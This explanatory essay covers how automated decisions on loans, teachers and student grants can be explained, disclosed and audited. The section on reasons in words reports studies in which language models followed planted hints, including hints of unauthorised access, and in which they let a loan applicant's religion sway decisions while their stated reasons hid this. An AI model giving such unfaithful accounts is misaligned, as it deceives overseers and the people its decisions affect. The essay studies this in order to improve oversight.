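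The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. One contained 4,937 American defendants with COMPAS risk scores, and another contained 1,000 German loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse for the loan data, which had 20 inputs. For news articles, where every word is an input, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images.

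In a 2022 study, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite explanation method, or did not know how to choose. Practice may have improved since then, but the methods still calculate different things.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models partly so that different methods of explaining their decisions agree. That could make a model simpler to explain. But comparing two methods is a useful check only if their results can differ, and a developer who trains the model to remove those differences loses that check.

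### What attributions cannot settle

The two banks with identical Shapley shares are an example of a general result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties. First, the shares must add up to the difference between the person's output and the comparison output. Second, if a model only adds up separate effects, each input must get the share it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, have both properties.

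The proof works by constructing a model that combines any given attribution with any given response of the output to small changes in one input. This is possible for any moderately flexible type of model, such as neural networks. Income could therefore have a share of +0.2 both in a model where more income raises the score and in one where it lowers the score. Somebody who sees only the +0.2 can't tell which model she has.

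Suppose an analyst uses attributions to judge whether more income would raise a score. Let p be the success rate she can guarantee across all models where it would, and q the rate she can guarantee across all models where it would not. Under the theorem, p + q is at most 1. She could reach a total of 1 without the attributions, by flipping a coin or always answering yes.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, five tables (including one on credit approval) and three image collections. They changed individual inputs, reran the networks and checked whether the outputs changed as the attributions had implied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and some other methods that use only the model's behaviour near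 the case did much better on some of the tables, though not on images.

The researchers recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times with changed inputs. In one of their examples, an analyst wants to know whether small changes to ten inputs move the output by more than 1 percent. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. A bank could easily do this, but the applicant has no access to the model and couldn't realistically submit 20,000 applications.

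This problem doesn't arise with simple models. If the score is a plain weighted sum, all the methods the researchers tested show correctly how the score responds to a change. But simplicity doesn't help when inputs are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete all at once, and includes a computer-checked version of the proof.

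For example, suppose income and rent carry almost the same information about borrowers. A bank could train two equally accurate models, one relying mostly on income and the other mostly on rent. A faithful ranking of the inputs has to put income first for one model and rent first for the other, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same for both models must either be unfaithful to one of them or leave the two inputs unordered, which makes it incomplete. A bank that retrains its model every few months could therefore give the same applicant different main reasons, each true of the model in use at the time.

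An operator can also make post-hoc explanations look harmless when the model is not, as work that Krishna and colleagues cite has shown.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

A faithful explanation may still fail to help, because somebody has to notice what is wrong. In the best-known test of this, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model.

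The first experiment had 1,250 participants. A control group had no model. The rest saw the same New York apartments and the same predictions, but the researchers varied how they presented the model. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw the formula behind it. The formula used either eight inputs or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area.

People who saw the two-input formula were better than the others at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-input model without its formula, even though most people would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting the prediction.

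The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the prediction was much too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not, even though the formula showed the cause. The second experiment had the same result with 750 new participants and prices closer to those in the rest of the United States.

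Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers showed some participants a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula practically disappeared for them.

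The participants were laypeople guessing prices for a small payment, so the results may not carry over to loan officers or caseworkers. But the formula was the actual model, so an unfaithful explanation can't account for the results. The results also fit what happened in Allegheny County, where workers who had already heard the call often resisted a wrong score. An organisation that wants its staff to catch errors should probably have them record their own view first and flag unusual cases, instead of only adding an explanation to the screen.

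Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists had a poor understanding of common explanation tools and could not use them effectively to find faults in models.

### Reasons in words

A language model can generate an explanation in sentences, which most people find much easier to read than a list of fractions. Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. These steps may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its decision.

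*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions that a step-by-step explanation of a decision would have to satisfy. Replacing any step with its opposite would have to change the answer, and the answer has to depend only on the stated steps. The explanation must include every critical factor, though not every internal calculation, and its reasoning should be correct by the standards of the relevant field, such as logic or law.

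Researchers often test these conditions by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. They then look at the cases in which the model switches to that answer. If the written reasoning never mentions the hint, it has left out something that changed the result. In an early test from 2023, which Barez and colleagues describe, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged example questions so that the correct option always had the same letter. The models' accuracy on later questions fell by as much as 36 percent, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

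In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, repeated the exercise with models trained to reason at length. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both mentioned hints less often on harder questions. One kind of hint was a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Anthropic reports that Claude disclosed this in 41 percent of cases and R1 in 19 percent. The unfaithful accounts were longer on average than the faithful ones, so lack of space was not the reason for the omissions.

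Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. Any short account of a large calculation leaves things out. In some models, more than half of the accounts that the hint test had flagged as unfaithful counted as faithful by other measures. With more computation, the chance that a model's reasoning mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90 percent in some settings. The researchers conclude that a missing hint is not enough to prove that reasoning is unfaithful, though they don't claim that all such reasoning is faithful.

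The percentages also depend on the grading method. Young (2026) argues in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that a figure such as R1's 39 percent is not an objective property of the model, because different ways of classifying the same kind of text give different rates. It is therefore safer to conclude that unmentioned influences are common than to rely on any particular number.

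Incompleteness is a weaker objection than it first appears when the aim is to locate faults. An accurate explanation that omits religion still does little to reassure an applicant who wants to know whether her religion counted against her.

It also matters which text people can see. *Models know they're being influenced. They just don't tell you* summarises 41,832 test runs on 12 models whose weights are public. The models acknowledged the hint about 87.5 percent of the time in their intermediate reasoning, but only 28.6 percent of the time in their final answers. A benefits office that stores only the final answer could therefore lose the passage that would have revealed the problem. The decision log should keep both the reasoning and the answer, although this is not always possible because several of the newest commercial models show only a summary of their reasoning. Models released in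 2026 still follow planted hints, and how often they acknowledge doing so varies widely between models.

Stated reasoning seems to be more reliable when the task is too hard to solve without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found this, and a 2026 study in which models kept writing reasons long after their answer was fixed. A capable model can probably decide on a short loan file without any written steps, so its stated reasoning may be less reliable in many of the cases that matter here.

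### Hidden influences on loans and jobs

Quiz questions with planted hints are quite unlike decisions about people. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used more realistic material, having seven language models decide on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, 1,336 job applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

Other language models proposed traits that might influence the decision and wrote two versions of each file that differed in one trait. If the trait had no effect, decisions should flip about equally often in both directions. The researchers reported a hidden influence if clearly more decisions flipped in one direction than the other and the trait appeared in the stated reasons in no more than 30 percent of the flipped cases.

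In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The refusal described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while the approval described the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither text cited religion. Across all the loan applications, the model approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 additional approvals in 2,500. Its explanations cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision flipped.

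Five of the seven models favoured women on loans without giving gender as a reason, and three favoured applicants with better English. The hidden effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race or ethnicity effects favoured minorities. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one trait related to race in 67.5 percent of its responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1, though Grok sometimes mentioned it only to call it irrelevant.

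This is the strongest evidence so far that written reasons can leave out what influenced a decision about a person, but it has limits. Most of the files were synthetic, and changing a name or a sentence can alter more than the intended trait. The method also finds only influences that a person or program has proposed for testing. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain traits, the method detected 85 percent of these biases. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may have different biases.

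Arcuschin and colleagues found these effects by changing one input and running the model again, as the work on attribution recommends. Reading the reasons in a single file would not have revealed them, because each of the two accounts of the debt ratio is plausible on its own. Many researchers still rely on such reasons. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involve chains of thought. In 21.7 percent, a central claim depended on the written reasoning being faithful. The share was 14 of 35 among papers on medicine and 3 of 13 among those on law and finance, though these are small numbers.

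### What explanations are still good for

Explanations are often the quickest way to find a wrong input. If the refusal letter states that the bank counted debts of $12,000, an applicant who owes $5,000 will see the mistake immediately, without knowing anything about the model. She could not have found it from the Shapley share of −½. An explanation should therefore include the values the system used and where they came from. This also applies in the EU, whose highest court has ruled that people can demand an explanation of how automated processing produced their credit score.

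A counterfactual explanation can also guide action. It gives the refused applicant two concrete targets, while a letter that lists only "income" and "debts" gives her none. The advice is sound only while the rule stays the same. If the bank raises its income limit to 32 while she is working towards 30, she will follow the advice and still be refused. A bank that gives such advice should say how long it will honour it.

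People can read a simple model directly, which avoids the risk that a separate explanation method misdescribes it. Researchers disagree about whether simple models are less accurate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite several studies in which simple models did as well as complex ones, while Krishna and colleagues note that complex models are often more accurate. A bank can find out by testing both on its own loans, and if the difference is small, it has little reason to choose the model that nobody can read. A readable rule also shows the limit of 30, so people can at least ask for the evidence behind it.

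A more general defence is that critics ask too much. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people hold software to a higher standard than human decision-makers, whose thinking is also opaque. We accept a judge's reasons in terms of facts and rules without expecting her to describe what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues think similar reasons should be enough for a machine.

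People partly reconstruct their reasons, too. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared several identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, nobody mentioned its position. The language models that followed the position of the right answer but wrote about something else did much the same. Murray-Rust and colleagues also cite research showing that people rely on mental shortcuts and social expectations when they explain things. The loan officer who gave two recent job changes as his reason may have been reacting to something he never noticed.

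The comparison with human decision-makers is a good argument against demanding a complete account of a model's internal calculations. It gives little support for trusting the reasons a model generates, since it mainly shows that people's reasons deserve some suspicion too. Societies also don't rely only on what officials say about themselves. According to *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018), people also expect that when they challenge an official's use of power, somebody can expose and review it. If software has to meet the same standard as people, its operators must allow that kind of review too.

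A higher standard for software is reasonable in one respect, because software is easier to test. A bank can run its model on 2,500 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's religion. It can't do this with a loan officer, who would soon notice what the test was about. A hidden bias in a model can also affect every applicant at every bank that uses it, not just the applicants whose files one officer reviews.

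## When is it justified to withhold information?

A bank can run its model on thousands of paired applications, but outsiders can do so only if the bank gives them access. Organisations often refuse, and some of their reasons are good. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes four: people may game the system, competitors may copy it, records may reveal private information, and details may help criminals. Each reason applies to only some of the information an organisation holds.

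### Gaming

Tax authorities check tax returns for signs that were associated with evasion in past audits. If an authority published its list of these signs, evaders would avoid them and continue evading, making the list useless.

Cofone and Strandburg take this danger seriously but argue that it arises only if four conditions all hold. The measure must be a fairly loose substitute for what the organisation wants to know. The disclosure must concern something people can change, and changing it must be worth the effort or expense. The change must also improve their result without making them more deserving of it.

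An organisation can disclose that its model uses age or criminal record, and describe the target variable, training data and type of model, with little risk of gaming. Applicants can't change any of these. The risk comes mostly from disclosing exact weights and thresholds for things that are easy to change or fake. In the invented scoring model that gives seven points for each year at an address, an applicant with 57 points could claim an extra year and pass the threshold of 60. The bank could prevent this without withholding the weights by checking addresses, which would also make the score more accurate.

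Only some of the ways people respond to a disclosure are gaming. An unqualified job applicant who invents work experience and is wrongly approved has gamed the software. If the software marks women down, a qualified woman who removes signs of her gender from her CV avoids a wrongful refusal. Someone who takes a course the job requires becomes a better candidate. Secrecy discourages all three responses, so an organisation that counts every strategic response as gaming overstates the harm of disclosure.

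### Trade secrets

If competitors can copy a scoring model that took years to develop, companies may invest less in building good ones. This risk can justify withholding code, parameters and sometimes the choice of inputs. It doesn't justify withholding error rates, because knowing how well a model performs doesn't show a competitor how to build it. Cofone and Strandburg think a company could also safely reveal its data sources and labels. They are probably too confident, because a lender's most valuable discovery may be that a certain kind of record predicts repayment.

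Whether competition justifies withholding information about a system depends largely on who paid for its development. A government that builds its own software has no competitors. If it orders a custom system, the price already covers the developer's costs. Competition is a more plausible reason for secrecy when a company sells a standard product to many customers.

Trade secrets normally give less protection over time, because competitors take a product apart or invent something similar. This happens less with decision systems. Competitors see only scattered results, and often only the deployer has the data needed to build the system. Secrecy can therefore last much longer than the original investment warrants. It can also reward poor work, since buyers who can't judge a system's quality may pay as much for a bad one as for a good one.

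### Privacy and security

Training data and decision logs contain other people's records, and even the result of a decision can be sensitive. Kroll and colleagues point out that news of a tax audit may reveal something about a person's finances. People who apply for US immigrant visas through the Diversity Visa Lottery don't want it known that they applied, and winners may face reprisals from people who suspect them of having secretly worked for the US government.

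Privacy is a strong reason not to publish individual records, but it doesn't justify refusing people access to their own records or withholding statistics about groups large enough that nobody can identify the members.

The security argument resembles the one about gaming, but the harm can be much greater. In an example from Cofone and Strandburg, police identify members of a gang by watching who enters its hideout. If the gang finds out, it will move, or invite outsiders to parties there to confuse the police. This justifies keeping the address secret until the raid, but not the legal basis for the surveillance or how many of the people arrested turned out to have nothing to do with the gang.

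### Imperfect agents

An organisation may give any of these reasons when its real motive is to hide a bad system. Cofone and Strandburg analyse this as a *principal-agent problem*, which arises when someone (the principal) relies on another party (the agent) whose work is hard to observe. They treat the public as the principal, and government bodies and private firms as its agents when they make important decisions about people. This description fits a bank less well, because a bank also answers to its owners, but the argument only requires that the bank has legal duties, such as not discriminating, and could save money by neglecting them.

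The interests of agent and principal first diverge when the organisation designs or buys a system. A cheap measure saves the organisation money, while the people whom the measure misjudges bear most of the harm. The organisation may also concentrate on avoiding the mistakes that attract blame. Officials who release a defendant will hear about it if he commits another crime, but they will rarely hear about someone they jailed needlessly. Cofone and Strandburg cite a finding that at least 99.4 percent of the predictions made by PredPol, a program that forecasts crime for police departments, were false alarms. They attribute this to the incentives of the departments that buy the program, which will complain about a missed crime but not about a false alarm.

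An organisation that discloses how its system makes decisions risks embarrassment, lawsuits and competition, while most of the benefits go to other people. It will justify secrecy by saying that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help people game the system, even if its real reason is that the system is bad. Outsiders therefore need a way to judge that claim without relying on the organisation's word.

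### Error profiles as a test

Cofone and Strandburg propose first disclosing two kinds of information that they consider harmless to reveal: the error profile, and how favourable and unfavourable decisions are distributed across groups. If the errors are strongly skewed towards one kind of mistake or one group of people, this creates a *rebuttable presumption* in favour of further disclosure, meaning that the organisation must reveal more unless it can justify the pattern.

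An overall error rate could hide a difference between groups, especially if the group with the higher error rate is small. If 78 percent of applicants belong to a group with a 3 percent error rate and the other 22 percent to a group with a 35 percent error rate, the overall rate is only about 10 percent.

The strength of the arguments for secrecy depends on how good the system is. Suppose a charity wants to hire people who are devoted to community service. If it requires five years of volunteering for ten hours a week, hardly anyone will fake that to get the job. A single stint of ten hours would be easy to fake, but it would be a poor measure even if nobody faked it, because people volunteer briefly for many reasons. In general, a measure that makes few mistakes is hard to game. A system for locating a gang's hideout is an exception, since the gang can move whenever it likes.

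| Quality of the system | Danger of gaming | Case for trade secrecy | Disclosure that Cofone and Strandburg favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: few errors of either kind, in every group | Usually small | Strongest, if there is a commercial market | Full if no commercial interests are involved, otherwise limited |
| Moderate | Sometimes serious, but disclosure may also help people correct errors | Sometimes plausible, but weak if one group fares worse | The public learns what people can't game, and an oversight body learns more |
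| Low: many errors of both kinds | Hardly matters, since the results are already unreliable | Weak, since there is little worth copying | Extensive |

A low-quality system may be defensible, for example as a cheap first screening before a careful review, but the organisation has to explain why. Systems of moderate quality are the hardest to judge. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret measure that people could game is sometimes the best available, because a better one would cost too much.

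The types of errors a system makes can also show whether its operator is sincere about withholding information to prevent gaming. Gaming produces wrongful approvals, so if the system already makes many of these and the operator has done little about them, a sudden concern about gaming is suspicious. The concern is more credible if the system makes few wrongful approvals and many wrongful refusals. But disclosure would then also help more people, because many of those refused deserved a different result.

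The test works better for systems than for individual cases. If a system with a low error rate wrongly refuses someone, she needs her own record as much as anyone else does, and the low error rate does not justify withholding it.

### Who measures the errors?

Cofone and Strandburg want developers to calculate the error profile and publish their method, because developers have the data and know the system best. But developers are also among the imperfect agents the test is meant to detect, and they would choose the test cases and decide what counts as a right answer. If the developer of the health-care model had measured errors against spending, for example, the model might have qualified for more secrecy. An outside body should therefore check at least a sample of the cases.

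Publishing error profiles probably also does harm in some cases. If a tax authority revealed that it misses most evasion by small restaurants, some restaurant owners would conclude that they could evade tax without being caught. In such cases the detailed profile should go to an oversight body, and the public should get a less detailed one.

The most serious difficulty with disclosing error profiles is that often nobody knows the right answers. Cofone and Strandburg give three replies. First, an organisation that can't produce an error profile for an important system has failed a minimum standard, and policymakers might well ban the system's use. Second, even without knowing the right answers, anyone with the results can compare how often each group gets a favourable decision. Third, a duty to disclose error profiles would make organisations collect the information they now lack.

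The third reply is the most convincing, at least where collecting the information is feasible. A bank may be able to approve some applicants at random, but a court can't reasonably release dangerous defendants at random to improve its statistics. The first reply is fair if an organisation never tried to measure its errors, but harsh if it tried and couldn't. The second gives investigators a starting point, but approval rates can differ because the groups differ in their ability to repay, and equal rates can hide many mistakes within each group. A presumption based on approval rates alone should therefore be easier to rebut than one based on measured errors.

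### The Houston teachers

From 2011 to 2015, the public school district in Houston, Texas, rated many of its teachers with a system called EVAAS, which the software company SAS developed and licensed to the district. Roughly, the system calculated the difference between the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests and the state average, then divided that difference by a measure of its statistical uncertainty. A score below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories, "well below" average, while a score of −1.99 was enough for the next category, "below" average.

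The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in one year it reported that 25 percent of them had left. The teachers' union and several teachers sued. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), teachers received general explanations of their scores and a list of their pupils, but SAS treated the software as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district. The district never checked the scores itself. It admitted that teachers could not recalculate their own scores, and the teachers' expert also failed to do so, although he had much more access to the code.

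The district also admitted that mistakes could occur but told teachers it would not promptly correct them. Changing one teacher's data meant paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which could change every other teacher's score. The court noted that a teacher would therefore need the data behind all the other scores to verify her own.

The court relied on a 1982 precedent about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so the samples could not be retested, and a description of its general methods was not an adequate substitute. The Houston judge concluded that the teachers, too, had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He let them pursue their claim under the constitutional right to a fair procedure but did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. He wrote that if a public body bases such important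 decisions on secret algorithms that make a fair procedure impossible, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

The case ended in a settlement. According to AFT, the national union to which the Houston teachers' federation belongs, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on these scores as long as the teachers can't independently test or challenge them.

The teachers lost their other claims, including one that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. The judge held that the constitution allows governments to use imprecise methods. The ruling therefore protects a teacher's chance to check the calculation but gives her little help if the calculation is correct and the method is poor.

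The case also exposes a gap in Cofone and Strandburg's test. Nobody knows for certain how effective a teacher is, so the parties could have argued endlessly about the error profile. Checking the calculation, however, required only the formula, the code and the test results. Trade secrecy was an obstacle to that check, but privacy would have been one even if SAS had disclosed all its trade secrets, because the test results include the records of other teachers' pupils.

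### Different information for different people

One way around both obstacles is to show sensitive material only to people who must keep it confidential. Cofone and Strandburg consider public disclosure best in principle. They think organisations can usually publish a system's intended uses, data sources and monitoring plans, as well as its error profiles and how well the data represent the people concerned. General descriptions are also safe to publish but often not very informative. A company can say that its hiring software follows a principle of fairness without revealing that most of the CVs used to train the software came from men.

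More sensitive details can go to smaller audiences. Independent auditors can examine code and data under a confidentiality agreement, and a specialised government agency can review them. In a lawsuit, a judge can restrict documents to the other side's lawyers and experts, or read them alone. EU law also provides for confidential review by a court or authority. Unions and public interest groups could play a similar role for the people they represent.

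Disclosure can also happen in stages, with more detail required if the first results look bad. Another possibility is a "walled garden", in which approved researchers may run certain tests but not copy the material. A company that patents part of its system has to publish that part, but gets an exclusive right to it in return.

Reviewers in these arrangements may have conflicts of interest. An auditor may go easy on the company that pays for the audit, and a government agency is probably better at supervising private firms than other parts of the same government. Reviewers need to understand data science and the field in which the algorithm is used. They also need complete access. In Houston, the teachers' expert saw far more than the teachers did and still couldn't reproduce a score.

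### Proof without disclosure

Confidential review still requires everyone else to trust the reviewer. If an organisation publishes its rule instead, people still can't tell whether it applied that rule to them. Kroll and colleagues propose using cryptography to address both problems. The organisation first commits to a rule, then proves for each decision that this rule produced the result, without having to reveal the rule to the public.

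A bank that wants to keep its threshold of 60 secret can use a *cryptographic commitment*. It writes its rule in a file, adds a long random number, runs both through a public mathematical function that produces a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the rule from the string. Without the random number, a competitor could try every threshold from 0 to 100 until one produced the same string. If a court later demands the rule, the bank hands over the file and the random number, and the court can recompute the string. A file with a threshold of 65 would produce a different string, so the bank can't secretly replace the rule.

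To show that it used the rule it committed to, the bank also needs a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For each applicant, the bank would commit to the rule, the applicant's data and the result, then prove that the rule, applied to the data, gives that result. Since the commitment to the rule is the same for everyone, applicants can be sure that the bank didn't apply a special rule to them. If the bank published that commitment before they applied, they also know that it didn't design the rule with them in mind. The same technique can prove certain properties of a rule, for example that an applicant's score would have been the same if her gender had been different.

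Kroll and colleagues use the US visa lottery as an example. It announced incorrect results for 2012 because of programming errors. Its software used random numbers that nobody could reproduce, so even an expert with the complete code couldn't have checked a draw. They suggest that independent organisations or the applicants help choose a starting number, from which the program would calculate all the others. The government could then prove that the draw followed the rules without naming any applicants. It would be harder to prove that every entry belonged to a real person, because a dishonest official could add fake entries.

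The proofs show that an organisation used the same rule for everyone, but not that the rule is right, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. Robodebt would have passed such a check, since the software applied the same faulty averaging to everyone. The proofs also don't show that the data are correct. In Houston, they could have shown a teacher that her score followed from SAS's committed program and data, but she would still have had to find out whether the data were accurate and the program free of bugs. If a loan officer makes the final decision, a proof about the score doesn't cover his decision.

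The computing required depends on how much calculation there is to prove. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies these methods to court orders for secret surveillance and reports that they run efficiently. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* extends them to cases where both the rules and the records are secret. The public could then confirm that officials had followed some rule without learning what it was, but this would do little to reassure anyone who suspects that the rule itself is the problem.

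Language models require much more computation. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, presents a method for proving that a provider ran the model it advertises, and not a cheaper one, while keeping the model's parameters secret. Projecting from measurements on smaller models, Wang estimates that a proof for the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, would take about 14 minutes, or about two minutes with twelve graphics processors in parallel. The proof would take up only about 83 kilobytes.

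A bank with 30 days to answer an application could wait 14 minutes for a proof. But many current language models are thousands of times larger than GPT-2, so proving every decision they make is not yet practical. Wang suggests checking only a sample of decisions or the most sensitive layers of the model, though a dishonest provider might then escape detection. A conventional credit score takes far less calculation, so the technical obstacles are much smaller. Kroll and colleagues suggest that legislators could require private firms either to use such proofs or to open their code and data, at least to the courts.

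## What can auditors do with disclosed information?

An audit is a structured examination of a system or the decision process around it. When something goes wrong, the auditor's main task is to find the step that caused it. Suppose the bank approves 30 percent of car-loan applicants from group A and 20 percent of those from group B. The gap may be due to a difference in the groups' ability to repay, or to a fault in the inputs, the target variable, the model, the thresholds or the loan officers' decisions.

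### Is the gap real?

Before looking for a cause, the auditor has to rule out chance. If she draws only 50 applications from each group, she could easily find 15 approvals in one and 10 in the other even if the bank treats both groups alike.

Statisticians choose a sample size that keeps two kinds of false result rare. At the 5 percent level, an auditor will wrongly report a difference in 5 percent of the cases where none exists. With 80 percent power, she will detect a real gap of the expected size 80 percent of the time. In the standard formula for comparing two rates, these choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. The sample needed from each group is

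n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8] / (0.3 − 0.2)² = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290.

The term in square brackets is the chance variation in the two approval rates. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small gaps require much larger samples. To detect a difference between approval rates of 30 and 25 percent, the auditor needs about 1,250 people per group. The 290 must also be people to whom the question applies, so to compare wrongful refusals at similar rates, she needs 290 people per group who would have repaid.

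Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits to see how often small samples mislead. In one simulation, they trained a model to predict reoffending, using the records of more than 25,000 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, and then drew samples like those an auditor might receive. The real gap between Black and white people was 7 percentage points, to the disadvantage of Black people, but in 25 percent of the samples of 500 people the model appeared to disadvantage white people instead. With samples of 1,000 people, this still happened more than 10 percent of the time. An organisation can therefore seem cooperative while handing over too few records for an auditor to tell reliably which group its model disadvantages.

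### Searching for the faulty step

If the gap is real, the auditor can count how many people from each group pass each step. Suppose the bank received 1,000 applications from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved automatically (70 points or more) | 180 | 140 |
| Read by a loan officer (60 to 69 points) | 240 | 240 |
| Approved by the officer | 120 | 60 |
| Refused automatically (below 60 points) | 580 | 620 |
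| Approved in total | 300 | 200 |

Of the 100 missing approvals in group B, 40 are due to the automatic decisions and 60 to the officers. The officers approved half of the files they read from group A and a quarter of those from group B. An auditor who stopped at the first difference would have missed the other. Once an auditor has found both, she can test each step separately.

| Step | Test | Record needed | Result that clears it | Result that implicates it |
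|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Check a sample of files against payslips and credit records, correct them and score them again | Inputs as the system received them, with their sources | The gap in scores stays the same | The gap shrinks |
| Target variable | Compare people with the same score on a second measure, such as the bank's losses | The definition of the target, and the second measure | Losses are equal at the same score | Group B causes smaller losses at the same score |
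| Model | Compare predicted and actual late payments in each group | Scores and later payments | Predictions are equally accurate | Group B pays late less often than predicted |
| Thresholds | Recalculate approvals at other thresholds | All scores, with dated thresholds | The gap is similar at any reasonable threshold | The gap depends on a threshold that the bank can't justify |
| Staff | Compare officers' decisions on people with the same score | Decision logs, files and staff instructions | Approval rates match, or the files explain the difference | Rates differ and the files don't explain why |

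The tests for the target and the model are similar, but a system can pass one and fail the other. The American health-care model, for example, would have passed the model test but failed the target test. For loans, both tests cover only applicants the bank approved.

Cobbe and colleagues warn that missing records can also lead auditors to look for the fault in the wrong place. If the bank had kept its scores and final results but not the officers' decisions, an auditor would have seen a gap in the scores and might have blamed the model for all 100 missing approvals.

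Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, carried out a search of this kind on student grants, summarised in *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*. From 2012 to 2023, the agency (DUO) checked whether students who received a grant for living away from their parents really lived elsewhere. A simple rule gave each student a risk score based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address, and staff then chose whom to investigate. In 2023, journalists reported that more than 95 percent of the students who appealed against DUO's decisions had a migration background.

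DUO did not record students' origins, so the national statistics office calculated the make-up of the group at each step. Algorithm Audit compared these figures with those for all grant recipients. The risk score put students with a non-European background at a disadvantage, because they were more likely to attend vocational training and live near their parents. The staff's selection then increased the disparity. The appeal procedure showed no bias. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that students with a non-European background received more visits from inspectors even when their risk was low, which is further evidence that the score was not the only cause.

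Inspectors also found more violations among these students, but mainly because they had checked more of them. Anyone who saw only the list of violations could have taken it as proof that the risk score worked.

Auditors often have no data on people's origins. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that doesn't need such data. The researchers used a program to sort 214,599 students into clusters by the three inputs and find clusters that the rule treated very differently. In the worst-affected cluster, DUO's rule classed half of the students as high risk, compared with 3 and 19 percent in the other two. The researchers then checked the result using the statistics office's figures, and estimated that 41 percent of the worst-affected cluster had a non-European background, against 10 and 17 percent in the others. The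 method can suggest where to look, but people still have to judge whether a pattern is unlawful. It also couldn't show how often the rule was wrong, because DUO knew the correct classification only for the 3,179 students it had investigated.

### How much access does an auditor need?

An auditor who has only aggregate results can establish that a gap exists but usually not where it arises. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only confusion matrices to examine the tax authority's model for detecting childcare benefit fraud. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the institute's analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

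Aggregate results are also fairly easy to share safely. Zaccour and colleagues added random noise to confusion matrices, a technique called *differential privacy* that makes it hard to learn anything about an individual. When the data covered more than 5,000 people, the estimated gaps stayed reliable even under strong privacy protection.

The next level of access lets an auditor submit invented cases and see the results. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this *black-box* access and give several reasons why it isn't enough. The auditor can't try every possible input, so she finds only the failures that her test cases trigger. She can't examine the parts of a system separately, for example a language model and the filter that screens its answers. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the results for those cases without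 fixing the underlying fault. Even when a query reveals a failure, the auditor learns little about its cause or remedy.

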